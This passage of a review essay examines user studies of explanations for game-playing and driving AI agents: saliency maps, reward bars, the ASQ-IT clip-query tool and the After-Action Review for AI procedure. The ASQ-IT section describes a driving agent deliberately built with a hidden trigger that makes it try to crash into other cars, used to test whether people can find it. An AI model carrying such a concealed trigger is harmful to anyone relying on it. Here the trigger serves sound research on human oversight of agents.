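where s′ is the altered state. A bright fort in the health map means that the estimate depends heavily on that fort's health. The map doesn't show whether more health would raise the estimate or lower it.

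The researchers told participants that the saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to grasp but invites people to read intentions into the maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents and found that the explanations researchers draw from the maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. It recommends using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps helped people predict a Pacman-playing agent's moves no more than ordinary screenshots did.

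Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. The students were divided into four groups of about 30, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and wrote down why. They saw the move and any explanation only afterward, so each prediction could draw only on explanations of earlier moves. Having to give reasons every time may have made participants think harder than usual, but all four groups had to do it.

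### How the researchers scored understanding

At the end, participants wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers coded these answers with 18 codes and gave most of the codes a number of points. These are some of them:

| What the answer included | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent follows a consistent rule | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies in preference to friends | 25 |
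| It generally prefers large forts to small ones | 12.5 |
| It generally prefers targets with more health | 12.5 |
| It takes future actions into account | 5 |
| It overestimates future penalties for harming friends | 10 |
| It protects its own tank as much as possible (false) | −15 |

The first five items add up to full marks, and extra insights could raise a score further. A participant who mentioned all five but also thought the agent protected its tank would get 85. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2%, and one of them coded the rest. The points reflect the designers' view of what matters about the agent, but the researchers found that changing the smaller bonuses and penalties had little effect on the comparison between groups.

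Participants who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over the control group. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, with everyone else, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

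The written answers also suggest that the two types of explanation taught people different things. Ten of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps, and nine of the 13 who said it looked ahead had seen reward bars. About half of all participants saw each type, so these splits could easily be due to chance.

Stronger evidence comes from a real flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to try out actions, and it kept predicting penalties for this after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants recognised the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of all eight having seen them would be about one in 250. But more than 50 other participants saw the same bars and didn't mention the flaw.

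### Why no explanation won throughout

The explanations looked less helpful when participants had to predict the agent's decisions. No group was consistently the most accurate, and none improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither, the control group, did best. At one of these, a control participant correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friends and how much health the enemies had, and predicted incorrectly. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could add little.

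Almost everyone failed to predict some of the agent's other decisions. Twice it attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group did better at predicting the target than a random guess among the four options. In one of these cases, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, possibly because they needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its estimates. The bars did seem to help when the agent ignored an enemy tank that threatened a friend. Many participants without bars expected the agent to defend its friend, as they would have done, while those with bars could see that it stood to gain more points from a fort.

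These cases also show that a good description doesn't guarantee a good prediction. "It prefers targets with more health" earned points because it is generally true, but it would have led to wrong predictions for the two decisions where the agent chose a target of middling strength. A person deciding whether to delegate to the agent needs to know when such rules fail.

Explanations also take effort to use. Participants who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only the maps, by about half a standard deviation. At every decision, showing both explanations added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. Participants who had both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. But they could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only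 one, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra burden came from combining two kinds of explanation and how much came from having more to read.

Participants who saw the bars often predicted the agent's move by first imagining its next set of bars. Those who had only bars did this on about 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with one for those who had only saliency maps. The bars-only group also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. As in the StarCraft study, participants seem to have attended to one source of information at the expense of another, even though nothing on the screen was moving.

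### Requesting evidence about a driving agent

A designer can let people request the evidence they want instead of choosing an explanation for everyone. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that does this for an agent driving a car on a simulated four-lane motorway. Users use menus to specify where the car should be at the start and end of a clip, and what should change or stay the same in between. They might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and at some point is no longer behind a car. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a formal notation for how things change over time, and searches a library of recorded driving for matching clips.

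The researchers tested whether the system could help people find a fault. They built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car in the overhead view of the road, then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Because the researchers had planted this trigger, they could tell whether a participant's conclusion was right, which Penney and colleagues could not do.

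Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning thought aloud while they looked for the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out clips of important moments. The HIGHLIGHTS users could only step through the 40 clips in order. After a practice task with a different faulty agent, all the students watched two clips of the fault, proposed possible triggers and then tried to confirm or refute them.

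One participant, A3, noticed that the car was above another car in both clips. It was also in lane 2 both times, but that might have been a coincidence. A3 therefore hypothesized that the trigger was being above another car, either in any lane or only in lane 2. To find out which, A3 planned to look for clips where the car was above another but not in lane 2. A3's confidence was 5 out of 7 because there had been only two clips to go on.

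A3 first requested clips that started in lane 2 above another car, and said, "Okay, it looks like it's starting to lose control." This fitted both hypotheses. A3 then left the lane unspecified, but most of the clips returned were still in lane 2, so A3 requested particular lanes, such as a start in lane 3 and an end in lane 4. A3 also considered a third possibility, that lane 2 was enough on its own, and quickly refuted it with another request. After seven requests and 28 clips, A3 correctly settled on the combination of lane 2 and being above a car, with a confidence of 6.

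An interview after the task might have recorded only that A3 believed the trigger was being above a car in lane 2, which was already one of A3's first guesses. The think-aloud shows that A3 had better grounds for this belief by the end, having looked for evidence against it and ruled out two alternatives. Another participant, A7, first thought that the car went wrong when it fell behind and tried to catch up, but after nine requests and 72 clips noticed the pattern and gave the right answer.

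The researchers scored each answer from 0 (unrelated to the trigger) to 3 (exactly right). The average score among ASQ-IT users rose from 1.0 for their first hypotheses to 1.88 for their final answers, and four of the eight identified the exact trigger. Six of the eight revised their hypotheses, and four of those six improved their scores. Among HIGHLIGHTS users, the average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and one of the five finished with the exact trigger. Three of the five had included the exact trigger among their first hypotheses but gave it up for a more general answer that was only partly right.

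Amitai and colleagues call this a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but that claim is too strong for a study of 13 people. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better hypotheses and so had less room to improve. The participants' comments are more persuasive because they suggest why a fixed set of clips might hinder people. All five HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they lacked control over what they saw. One watched 108 clips in the final task and said that even 100 more like them wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

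The first author also sat with every participant and answered questions about the systems. He explained to A3, for example, that ASQ-IT shows only clips that match a request, so A3 couldn't request a behavior and see the agent fail at it. Amitai and colleagues argue that his presence affected both groups equally, but he had helped create one of the two systems and may have been better at helping people use it.

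The test also suited ASQ-IT because its menus let users specify lanes and positions relative to other cars, which defined the trigger. Participants in an earlier usability study had asked to specify speed too, but the menus didn't offer it, so a fault that depended on speed would have been harder to find.

### Differences between assessors of the same agent

All ten StarCraft pairs watched the same match, but they spent between 21 and 61 minutes on it. One pair asked 89 questions, while two pairs asked one each. The pairs noted between four and 28 key decisions about fighting, and two pairs noted none about new bases. In effect, they were judging the player on different evidence, so they could have disagreed about its competence without disagreeing about any event.

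Everyone in the four-towers game saw the same 14 decisions, but their understanding of the agent still varied widely. Among people who saw both explanations, and among those who saw neither, understanding scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points, more than the 23-point gap between the two groups' averages. Many people who saw no explanation must therefore have understood the agent better than some who saw both.

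Experience may partly explain this. Without reward bars, participants who had played similar strategy games for at least ten hours tended to describe the agent better (r = 0.44 in the control group and 0.31 with saliency maps). This advantage disappeared with bars. Perhaps experienced players could infer some of what the bars show, but this explanation is tentative because only about five people in the control group lacked such experience.

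More searching didn't reliably lead to a better answer either. One ASQ-IT user found the exact trigger with two requests and eight clips, while another made eight requests, watched 16 clips and was only partly right. What they requested and what they concluded when a clip didn't fit probably mattered more than how much they watched. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, the Oregon State researchers look back on their experiments and conclude that participants spent much of their energy working out how to review an agent at all. The researchers devised the After-Action Review for AI to give people a process to follow.

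## The After-Action Review for AI and its first study

The U.S. Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to help units learn from training exercises. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) describes it as a professional discussion in which soldiers find out for themselves what happened and how they could do better. According to the U.S. Army Research Institute, confusion and stress during an exercise obscure how each person's actions contributed to the result, so even the people who observed and controlled the exercise may not know at first how well the unit did.

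The review leader gathers data beforehand and opens the discussion with the objectives and what the commander intended. The leader then asks what happened, encourages people with different views to speak, and summarizes events in a way the whole group accepts. The group discusses what went wrong and why, suggests improvements, and agrees on a plan for later training.

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes the review as the Army's way of giving feedback on collective training. Hospitals, fire crews and transport services have adapted it, and Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. But people in a debrief normally review their own work, so that result doesn't show that the method helps anyone judge an AI agent.

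### From a team debrief to one person's assessment

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the review for a person who has to decide whether and when to rely on an AI agent. They wanted a well-established procedure with a logical order that people could use during a task as well as after it. Their After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, follows a version that Taylor Sawyer and Shad Deering wrote for medical simulations.

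AAR/AI has one assessor instead of a team. In a military debrief, soldiers can say what they were trying to do and correct a colleague who has misunderstood them. The agent can't take part, so the assessor alone has to interpret a display of how it chose its action. Soldiers also use the debrief to plan how to do better next time, but in AAR/AI the assessor forms an opinion of the agent, which goes on playing as before.

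AAR/AI also changes the standard of comparison. An Army unit compares what happened with the commander's intent and with doctrine, the Army's agreed ways of fighting. Sawyer and Deering's version includes a "benchmark performance" step, which AAR/AI leaves out. The AAR/AI assessor instead compares the agent's play with their own idea of what should have happened, so someone who plays badly may mark down a good move.

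### The seven steps

This is how Mai and colleagues carried out each step in their first study:

| Step | Inner loop? | What the researcher did or asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | No | Explained the review and the game |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | No | Explained what the agent was trying to achieve |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | Yes | "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" |
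| 4. Identify what happened | Yes | Showed the three rounds, then asked the participant for a short account of them |
| 5. Examine why it happened | Yes | "Why do you think the rounds happened the way they did?" After the participant had filled in a card, the researcher showed the agent's explanation and asked them to think aloud about why the agent had acted as it did |
| 6. Formalise learning about this decision | Yes | "Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf?" Two more questions covered what the participant would change to improve the agent's decisions, and whether they would delegate "this category of decisions" |
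| 7. Formalise learning about the whole session | No | Gave the participant a questionnaire |

The researcher and participant repeat the inner loop until the game ends. Participants have to state an expectation before they watch each set of rounds, which makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious. But the word "should" makes the question ambiguous. One participant predicted that the enemy would invest in banelings (a type of unit) and the agent in marines. Another seems to have taken the question as a request for advice and said, "we have to use minerals to buy immortal here". If the agent then does something else, the first participant learns that their mental model was wrong, while the second may just think the agent played badly.

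Participants use the card to note anything good, bad or interesting about the rounds. Mai and colleagues borrowed the labels "good", "bad" and "interesting" from professional commentary on AlphaStar, an AI agent that plays StarCraft II. The cards save participants from remembering every decision and let researchers compare assessors later. Participants fill them in before they see the agent's explanation, so researchers get one judgement based on the play alone and another informed by the explanation.

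In step 6, participants answer a question about delegation twice, first for the decisions they have just watched and then for the whole category. Someone might accept the agent's latest purchase but not want it to manage a lane under attack. The two answers can therefore show the specificity of a person's trust, in Lee and See's sense.

### One decision in Tug of War

The StarCraft game in the study, Tug of War, has two lanes, and each player has a base, called a Nexus, in each. A player wins by destroying either enemy Nexus, and if all four survive 40 rounds, the player whose Nexus has the lowest health loses. Players receive 100 minerals a round, plus 75 for each pylon they own, up to three pylons. They spend the minerals on buildings, in only one lane at a time, without knowing what the opponent is buying.

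Each building produces one unit per round, and the unit marches towards the enemy Nexus without further orders. The three kinds of unit work like rock, paper, scissors. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. Marines cost 50 minerals, banelings 75 and immortals 200.

Even this simplified game offers many choices. A player with three pylons and one round's income of 325 minerals has 51 different purchase options, including buying nothing. With 1,000 minerals saved, there are 715.

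The agent uses three neural networks to choose among them. One ranks the possible purchases quickly so that the agent has to examine only the most promising. Another predicts the state of the game that will follow from both players' purchases. The agent uses these predictions to look two rounds ahead, and the third network estimates its chance of winning from each state at the end of that search. The agent then works back to the present using a rule called minimax:

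V(s) = max_a min_b V(T(s, a, b))

Here V(s) is the value of state s, a is the agent's purchase, b is the enemy's, and T(s, a, b) is the predicted next state. For each purchase it could make, the agent assumes that the enemy will reply with the one that leaves the agent worst off. It then chooses the purchase with the best worst case. This is a cautious assumption, because the real enemy has to buy without seeing what the agent has bought.

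Suppose a participant has reached decision point 22, the last in the study. She has said what she expected, watched the play and filled in a card. The researcher gives her a paper diagram of part of the agent's search. The current state is at the top, with bars for each side's buildings in each lane. The state's value is 0.162, so the agent's estimated chance of winning is about 16%.

The next row shows the agent's four highest-rated purchases, with values of 0.162, 0.112, 0.080 and 0.079. Four possible enemy replies appear below the best purchase. Three would leave the agent with about a 50% to 65% chance of winning, but the fourth would leave it with only 16%, so minimax gives the purchase a value of 0.162. The diagram then shows the predicted next state and repeats the same rows for a second round. Green numbers mark the most likely course of the game if both sides make the choices the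 agent rates best for them.

From this diagram, she could tell that the agent was probably losing and that its chosen purchase still had about twice the value of the third-best. She couldn't see why the other three purchases were worse, because the diagram showed enemy replies only to the best one. She also couldn't see why the last state was worth 0.162, because that number came directly from a neural network.

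### What the eleven students reported

Mai and colleagues recruited 11 students at Oregon State University who were familiar with real-time strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. Fewer than half had played such games for at least ten hours. Each session could last up to two hours, with about 30 minutes for the tutorial, 50 for the inner loop and 25 for the final questions. Pilot sessions had shown that participants wouldn't have time to discuss all 22 decisions, so they reviewed every third one and the last, eight in total. They watched the whole game but saw explanations for only those eight decisions.

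Many participants said the process had made their thinking more structured. One said it "kept it more organized, and therefore, more logical", and another that it "definitely directed me towards what I should be paying attention to". Penney and colleagues' students didn't have that kind of direction when they followed the fighting and missed new bases. Only one participant said the process hadn't helped. They thought their experience with strategy games already let them understand the agent.

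These comments are good evidence that participants liked having a structure, but weaker evidence that it improved their assessments. The researchers asked them whether the questions had helped them understand and assess the AI better, which is easy to say yes to. Mai and colleagues concede that the informal wording of the spoken interview could have influenced the answers. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed the agent without AAR/AI. The researchers added one only in a later controlled test.

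Participants' comments about what the questions made them do are more persuasive. One said they had wondered whether the agent was thinking in the long or short term, and whether their own decision would have been better. Another found it useful to check how well they understood the agent at one stage before going on to the next. Both participants were monitoring their own judgement as well as the agent's play, but they could still have been wrong about whether their decisions were better than the agent's.

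Some participants found the process repetitive. One said, "Some of this stuff kind of repeats," and another felt they could remember events without writing them down. A third liked looking back through the cards for mistakes. Mai and colleagues suggest letting assessors decide when to pause, as the students in Penney and colleagues' study did. This would reduce the repetition, but those students often overlooked decisions they considered important. Fixed stops also make people look at rounds in which little happens.

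The researchers also couldn't tell why some participants asked for far fewer clarifications as the session went on. These participants may have learned to read the diagrams or given up on them.

### Did participants take several perspectives?

Mai and colleagues claim that AAR/AI encouraged people to consider the agent from several perspectives. To support this, they coded participants' answers using a version of the intelligibility types, a list by Brian Lim and Anind Dey of the kinds of question a person can ask about a system. Penney and colleagues had used such codes to sort the questions students asked each other. In the AAR/AI study, the researchers asked the questions, so the codes show what kind of information each answer contained:

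- What: what is going on, such as which units are on the map.
- What Could: what might happen.
- Why Did and Why Didn't: the reasons for something the agent did or failed to do.
- How To: how to achieve a result, such as saving a Nexus.
- Inputs: the information the agent had to go on, such as the enemy's troops.
- Outputs: what the agent did as a result.
- Model: how the agent works in general.
- Judgment: how good or bad something was. The researchers had added this code in an earlier study.

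The researchers applied 750 codes to the answers to five of the questions. The table shows the percentage of each question's codes that were of each type. "Other" combines What, Why Didn't and Judgment, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Question | What Could | How To | Why Did | Inputs | Model | Outputs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen next? | 58 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
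| What actually happened? | 3 | 1 | 10 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 11 |
| Why did the rounds happen that way? | 5 | 2 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 23 | 4 |
| Why did the agent act as it did? (after the explanation) | 4 | 4 | 28 | 30 | 14 | 18 | 2 |
| What would you change? | 7 | 49 | 2 | 33 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Answers changed from one question to the next, but partly because the codes resemble the questions. Someone who says what should happen next will naturally talk about what could happen, and someone who suggests a change will talk about how to do better. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge this in their later account of the study, calling the first resemblance "an almost syntactic match". To show that AAR/AI broadened people's thinking, the researchers would need to know what participants talk about when given a neutral prompt, such as "tell me what you make of this".

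The Inputs code is harder to explain in this way because none of the questions asked what information the agent had, yet Inputs made up between 18% and 33% of the codes for every question. Dodge and colleagues suggest that participants who mentioned inputs when describing what happened may have been connecting causes with effects. This would be useful reasoning for an assessor. But a participant could also have mentioned the enemy's marines just because they were on the screen.

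Participants didn't say more about how the agent works after seeing the agent's explanation diagram. Before seeing it, they were asked why the rounds turned out as they did, and their answers contained 31 Model codes. Their answers afterwards contained 27, although those answers received more codes overall. The researchers also changed the question when they showed the diagram, so the comparison can't isolate the diagram's effect. Still, participants seem to have used the diagram mostly to discuss particular decisions.

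Only ten of the 750 codes were Judgment, which is surprising for a method of assessment. This may be partly because the table leaves out the questions about delegation. Neither Mai and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues report how many participants would have let the agent decide for them, or whether participants changed their answers during the game. These answers would have been the study's most direct evidence about trust.

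The rare codes are also less reliable than the overall agreement figure may suggest. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of these answers and reached a Jaccard index of 76.4%, then divided up the rest. Mai and colleagues consider 80% good, so they list the 76.4% as a weakness. The whole study had only 15 Judgment and Why Didn't codes, so the fifth that both researchers coded probably contained about three. Agreement was 82.4% for comments on the diagrams, which had a separate codebook.

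Even if AAR/AI broadens people's thinking, it may not help them solve problems. Mai and colleagues cite research on the benefits of diverse thinking but note that most of it concerns teams. In a team, one person may know something that another doesn't, or notice a mistake in someone else's reasoning. An AAR/AI participant brings the same knowledge to every question, and if she misreads the diagram, she may carry the mistake into all her later answers.

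Dodge and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on teams. Research has found that each intelligibility type has advantages and disadvantages, so considering several might make up for the weaknesses of each. For instance, a participant who has described a purchase still has to consider why the agent made it. The argument is plausible, but the study didn't test whether participants with more varied answers assessed the agent better.

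### What counted as evaluation

The researchers used Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify learning, to measure how deeply participants understood the agent. Its six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. All 11 participants reached evaluating at least once, and ten reached creating. Mai and colleagues consider evaluating especially important because an assessor has to take a position on the agent and justify it.

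AAR/AI requires this, since participants have to say whether they would let the agent decide for them. They had eight chances to reach the fifth level, and anyone who gave a reason could do so. Some of the reasoning was detailed. One participant blamed the agent's defeat on buying too many banelings in the top lane. The participant argued that banelings have to get close to their targets, so they were of little use against marines standing behind the enemy's own banelings.

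That diagnosis may be correct, but participants didn't have to be correct to reach the fifth level. The sixth level, creating, could be easy to reach too. One published example is a forecast that the enemy would buy banelings and the agent would buy marines, which doesn't seem very different from the predictions that all participants had to make. Dodge and colleagues say that the study shows "little to nothing" about whether people's mental models were accurate or useful. The Bloom result therefore shows that students without AI training could form and defend opinions about the agent, but it doesn't show that anyone should act on those opinions.

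### Reading a plan into the search tree

Some participants were confident about things the diagram couldn't show. One said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus". Another thought the agent's play had been "a whole game plan from the beginning". The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the diagram could not have contained such a plan.

Mai and colleagues say that these participants extrapolated too much from the diagrams. But the second participant's reason was that the agent had been increasing its troops in the bottom lane from the start. Participants could see this in the game itself, so the diagram may not have been the cause, or not the only one. The researcher had also just asked why the agent did what it did, and a long-term plan would be a natural answer if the question were about a human player.

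An agent can behave consistently without a long-term plan. If its networks give high values to states with a strong army in the bottom lane, it may build there round after round, even though each search extends only two rounds. Someone who notices the pattern might predict the next purchase correctly but wrongly assume that the agent is following a long-term plan. If the agent suddenly switched lanes, that person might think the switch was a clever feint and leave the agent in charge, when it had only responded to a change in the estimated values.

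Another participant noticed that the diagram didn't show how individual decisions fitted into a strategy, and said this had made their assumptions about future decisions less informed. They lacked the same information as the other two but seem to have been more aware that it was missing. The designers could have stated on the diagram that the search covered only two rounds, though we can't tell from the study whether this would have prevented the mistake.

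Participants also used the tree more carefully. One compared its predictions with what happened next and noted that the enemy had bought two more marines, as predicted. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes such checks as attempts to falsify the agent's theory of the game, and a failed prediction would reveal a flaw in the agent's reasoning. The tree suits this kind of check because it shows specific predictions that a person can check one round later.

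The win probabilities are much harder to check. At decision point 22, even a win wouldn't have proved the 16% estimate wrong. One participant accepted the agent's choices because they had "greater scores", while another wanted to know where the numbers came from. Two participants with experience of strategy games were especially critical. One of them doubted that the four purchases in the diagram were the best four and wanted to see every possible action and outcome. Seven of the 11 participants were happy with the size of the diagram, three wanted a larger one and one wanted a smaller one.

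Later work on this type of agent shows that they had good reason to question the tree. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a small group of AI experts and developers inspected the search trees of an agent for a real-time strategy game and found several significant flaws. In *Beyond Value* (2022), developers examined a Tug of War agent that won 80% to 90% of its games against various model-free agents. The trees from one game it lost contained 663 impossible states in which a player had units on the field but no buildings to produce them.

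The 11 students may have assessed a different agent from the one in *Beyond Value*. But if their agent made similar errors, a participant could have read the diagram correctly and still learned something false about the game. Mai and colleagues didn't compare participants' comments with a list of known faults, so they couldn't tell which criticisms were accurate.

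## Later tests of the After-Action Review for AI

In their second AAR/AI study, the researchers varied the explanation. In 2022, they compared people who used the procedure with people who didn't.

### Two views of one agent

For the second study, Dodge and colleagues recruited 22 students by the same criteria as before and randomly assigned each of them one of two explanations of the Tug of War agent. The model-based explanation was a search tree that showed the agent's five highest-rated purchases, the most effective enemy reply to each, the state the agent predicted would follow, and then a second round of the same. The model-free explanation showed only the current state and one value for each possible purchase.

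Both explanations described the same agent, and the researchers made the model-free version by cutting off the lower part of the tree. Two separately trained agents would have played differently, and participants might have favoured an explanation because its agent played better. But the values in the model-free version still came from a search two rounds deep, so the study compares two amounts of information about one agent. It doesn't show how people would judge an agent that chooses without predicting the future.

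Up to five students took part at once, so they wrote their answers instead of thinking aloud. They watched a game that the agent won in round 37 and reviewed seven decisions that had a large effect on the result. For each decision, they had four minutes to make a prediction, two minutes to study the explanation and another four to answer questions about what had happened, why, and what they would change. The researchers left out the questions about delegation this time, so the study provides no direct evidence about trust.

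Dodge and colleagues then picked out the written responses that clearly drew on the explanation, and not just on the game or the participant's own knowledge. Of 132 responses, 50 met this test. The researchers sorted them using three codes:

| What the participant did | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Reported what the explanation showed | 7 | 23 |
| Drew a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
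| Reported a flaw in the agent's reasoning, or found the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

These totals add up to 68, although only 50 responses met the test. Dodge and colleagues don't explain this, but the most likely reason is that one response could receive several codes. The figure of 132 supports this reading because it equals 22 participants times six questions, even though participants answered questions after each of seven decisions. The researchers may have treated everything a person wrote in answer to one question across the seven decisions as a single response, which could contain several remarks. The 20 and 48 are therefore counts of codes, not of people or responses, and a few people who wrote a lot could account for many of them.

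How the researchers selected remarks may also have widened the gap. A remark about a predicted future could only have come from the explanation. If someone with the model-free display wrote that one purchase was better than another, they might have been judging from the game, so the researchers would have had to leave it out. Dodge and colleagues say the study was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison of the two groups.

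### Disputing a strategy and catching an error

The two groups also reported different kinds of flaws. All four reports from the model-free group objected to the agent's strategy, and three of them were about round 36, when the agent bought nothing. One participant asked, "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" The agent won a round later, so saving its minerals did no harm in that game. These participants could say what they would have done instead, but they couldn't show that the agent had made a mistake.

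Participants with the model-based explanation could compare the agent's predictions with what happened next. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong," and later noted that another prediction had been correct. Dodge and colleagues call this falsification, because participants look for observations that contradict the agent's theory of the game. A participant in the first study had checked the tree in the same way, but the model-free display contained no predicted states to check.

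However, a failed prediction doesn't always reveal a fault. Because the agent uses minimax, the tree shows the enemy's most damaging purchase, which may not be its most likely one. One participant wrote that the enemy had "outsmarted" the agent by sending banelings along with the marines the agent expected. But the enemy may just have chosen a purchase that the agent had considered less dangerous. A prediction that breaks the game's rules, such as more troops than a player's buildings can produce, is stronger evidence of a fault.

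Participants also drew conclusions from what the display left out. Some in both groups wondered why the agent hadn't spent all its minerals. The agent had considered purchases that would have used them all, but the explanation didn't show any, so these participants concluded that it hadn't considered them carefully enough. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting people ask to see every action of a certain kind, much as ASQ-IT users could request clips of a certain kind of driving.

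Participants could already add purchases to the tree themselves, and those with the model-based explanation could also open more of the predicted futures. Yet 10 of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings only panned and zoomed, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show first. Some of the ten still questioned the agent's predictions, including both the participant who wrote about the marines and the one who wrote about the "outsmarted" agent. At the other extreme, one participant in the model-free group added 54 purchases to the tree.

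The shorter explanation doesn't seem to have made the task easier. Fifteen participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Median mental demand was 14.5 with the model-free explanation and 11 with the model-based one, but median frustration was 3 with the model-free explanation and 9 with the model-based one. With so few people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

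### An experiment with 65 people and ten bugs

Khanna and colleagues tested whether the procedure itself helps. They recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. About a third were not students. A coin toss assigned 33 people to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the comparison group. Everyone watched the same Tug of War game by video call, saw the same explanations and looked for problems in the agent's reasoning at two decisions. They could spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each decision.

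The explanation included five of the 20 purchases the agent had examined most closely: the two it rated highest, one from the middle and the two it rated lowest. For each purchase, participants could follow the agent's predictions for two rounds and see its estimated chance of winning.

The explanation of each decision showed five bugs, Khanna and colleagues' term for faulty reasoning by the agent. They wrote scripts to search the agent's predictions for objective errors, then checked the results by hand. Half the bugs came from the network that predicts the next state and half from the one that estimates the chance of winning. In one, a damaged Nexus regained its health, which the rules don't allow. In another, buying two marines instead of one turned an almost certain win into an almost certain defeat.

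Both groups predicted the agent's next purchase and then watched the agent make it. The comparison group wrote down what the agent had done, while the AAR/AI group also wrote down why they thought it had done so and what they would change. Once participants opened the explanation, those in the comparison group could move around it freely, mark anything that looked wrong and describe it. Those in the AAR/AI group had to finish each row before starting another. For every problem, they said what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change, and they could also give the problem a label of their own.

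### How the researchers scored the reports

A participant could earn two points for each bug, one for marking the right place and one for a correct description, with half a point for a partly correct description. If someone reported a bug several times, only their best location and best description counted. The scores use two measures, recall and precision:

Recall = S / (M × B)

Precision = S / (M × R)

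S is the participant's total points, M is the maximum for one bug (2), B is the number of bugs (10) and R is the number of problems the participant reported.

Suppose a participant called Nadia submits eight reports. Two are about the Nexus that regained its health, and one of these is completely right, so she earns 2 points. Two more are about the extra marine. In one she marks the right place but misdescribes the problem, and in the other she describes it partly correctly but marks the wrong place. Together these earn 1.5 points. A fifth report partly describes another bug and earns 0.5. The last three don't match any of the ten bugs. Her total is 4 points:

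Recall = 4 / (2 × 10) = 0.20

Precision = 4 / (2 × 8) = 0.25

Five of Nadia's eight reports were about real bugs, but her precision is 0.25 because two were repeats and she didn't get full marks for every bug. She would also have earned nothing for a real bug that wasn't on the researchers' list. A low precision score in this experiment therefore doesn't mean most of a person's reports were false alarms.

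These were the average results:

| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.51 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Khanna and colleagues class these effects as large for recall and medium for precision. The evidence for better recall is strong (p < 0.0001), but the evidence for better precision is much weaker (p = 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05). The AAR/AI group's recall is equivalent to fully identifying 2.3 of the ten bugs, compared with 0.8 for the other group.

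A larger share of the AAR/AI group found each of the ten bugs. Khanna and colleagues report an average odds ratio of 5.889 and say that AAR/AI participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. This overstates the difference, because the ratio compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than chances. If 40% of one group and 10% of another found a bug, the odds would be 0.67 and 0.11, a ratio of 6, but people in the first group would be only four times as likely to find it. The AAR/AI group's average recall score was about three times the other group's.

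### Which part of the procedure helped?

People who used AAR/AI found more partly because they reported more. On average, they submitted 2.1 times as many reports as the comparison group and earned 2.9 times as many points, or about 40% more points per report. If they had just reported indiscriminately, their precision would probably have fallen.

The AAR/AI group applied about 70 labels such as "no problem" or "ignore this" to things they had marked and then decided were fine. If the researchers counted these among the group's roughly 435 reports, its members reported fewer problems than the average of 13.2 reports suggests, but their precision was higher than 0.179.

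Khanna and colleagues write that the groups differed only in AAR/AI, but their version of it combined extra questions, a rule about rows, and labels. The questions may have made people reason more carefully, the rule may have stopped them from skipping parts of the explanation, and the labels may have helped them recognise the same error elsewhere. The first study used neither the rule nor the labels. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. If the comparison group had spent as long and checked every row in turn, it might have found many of the same bugs.

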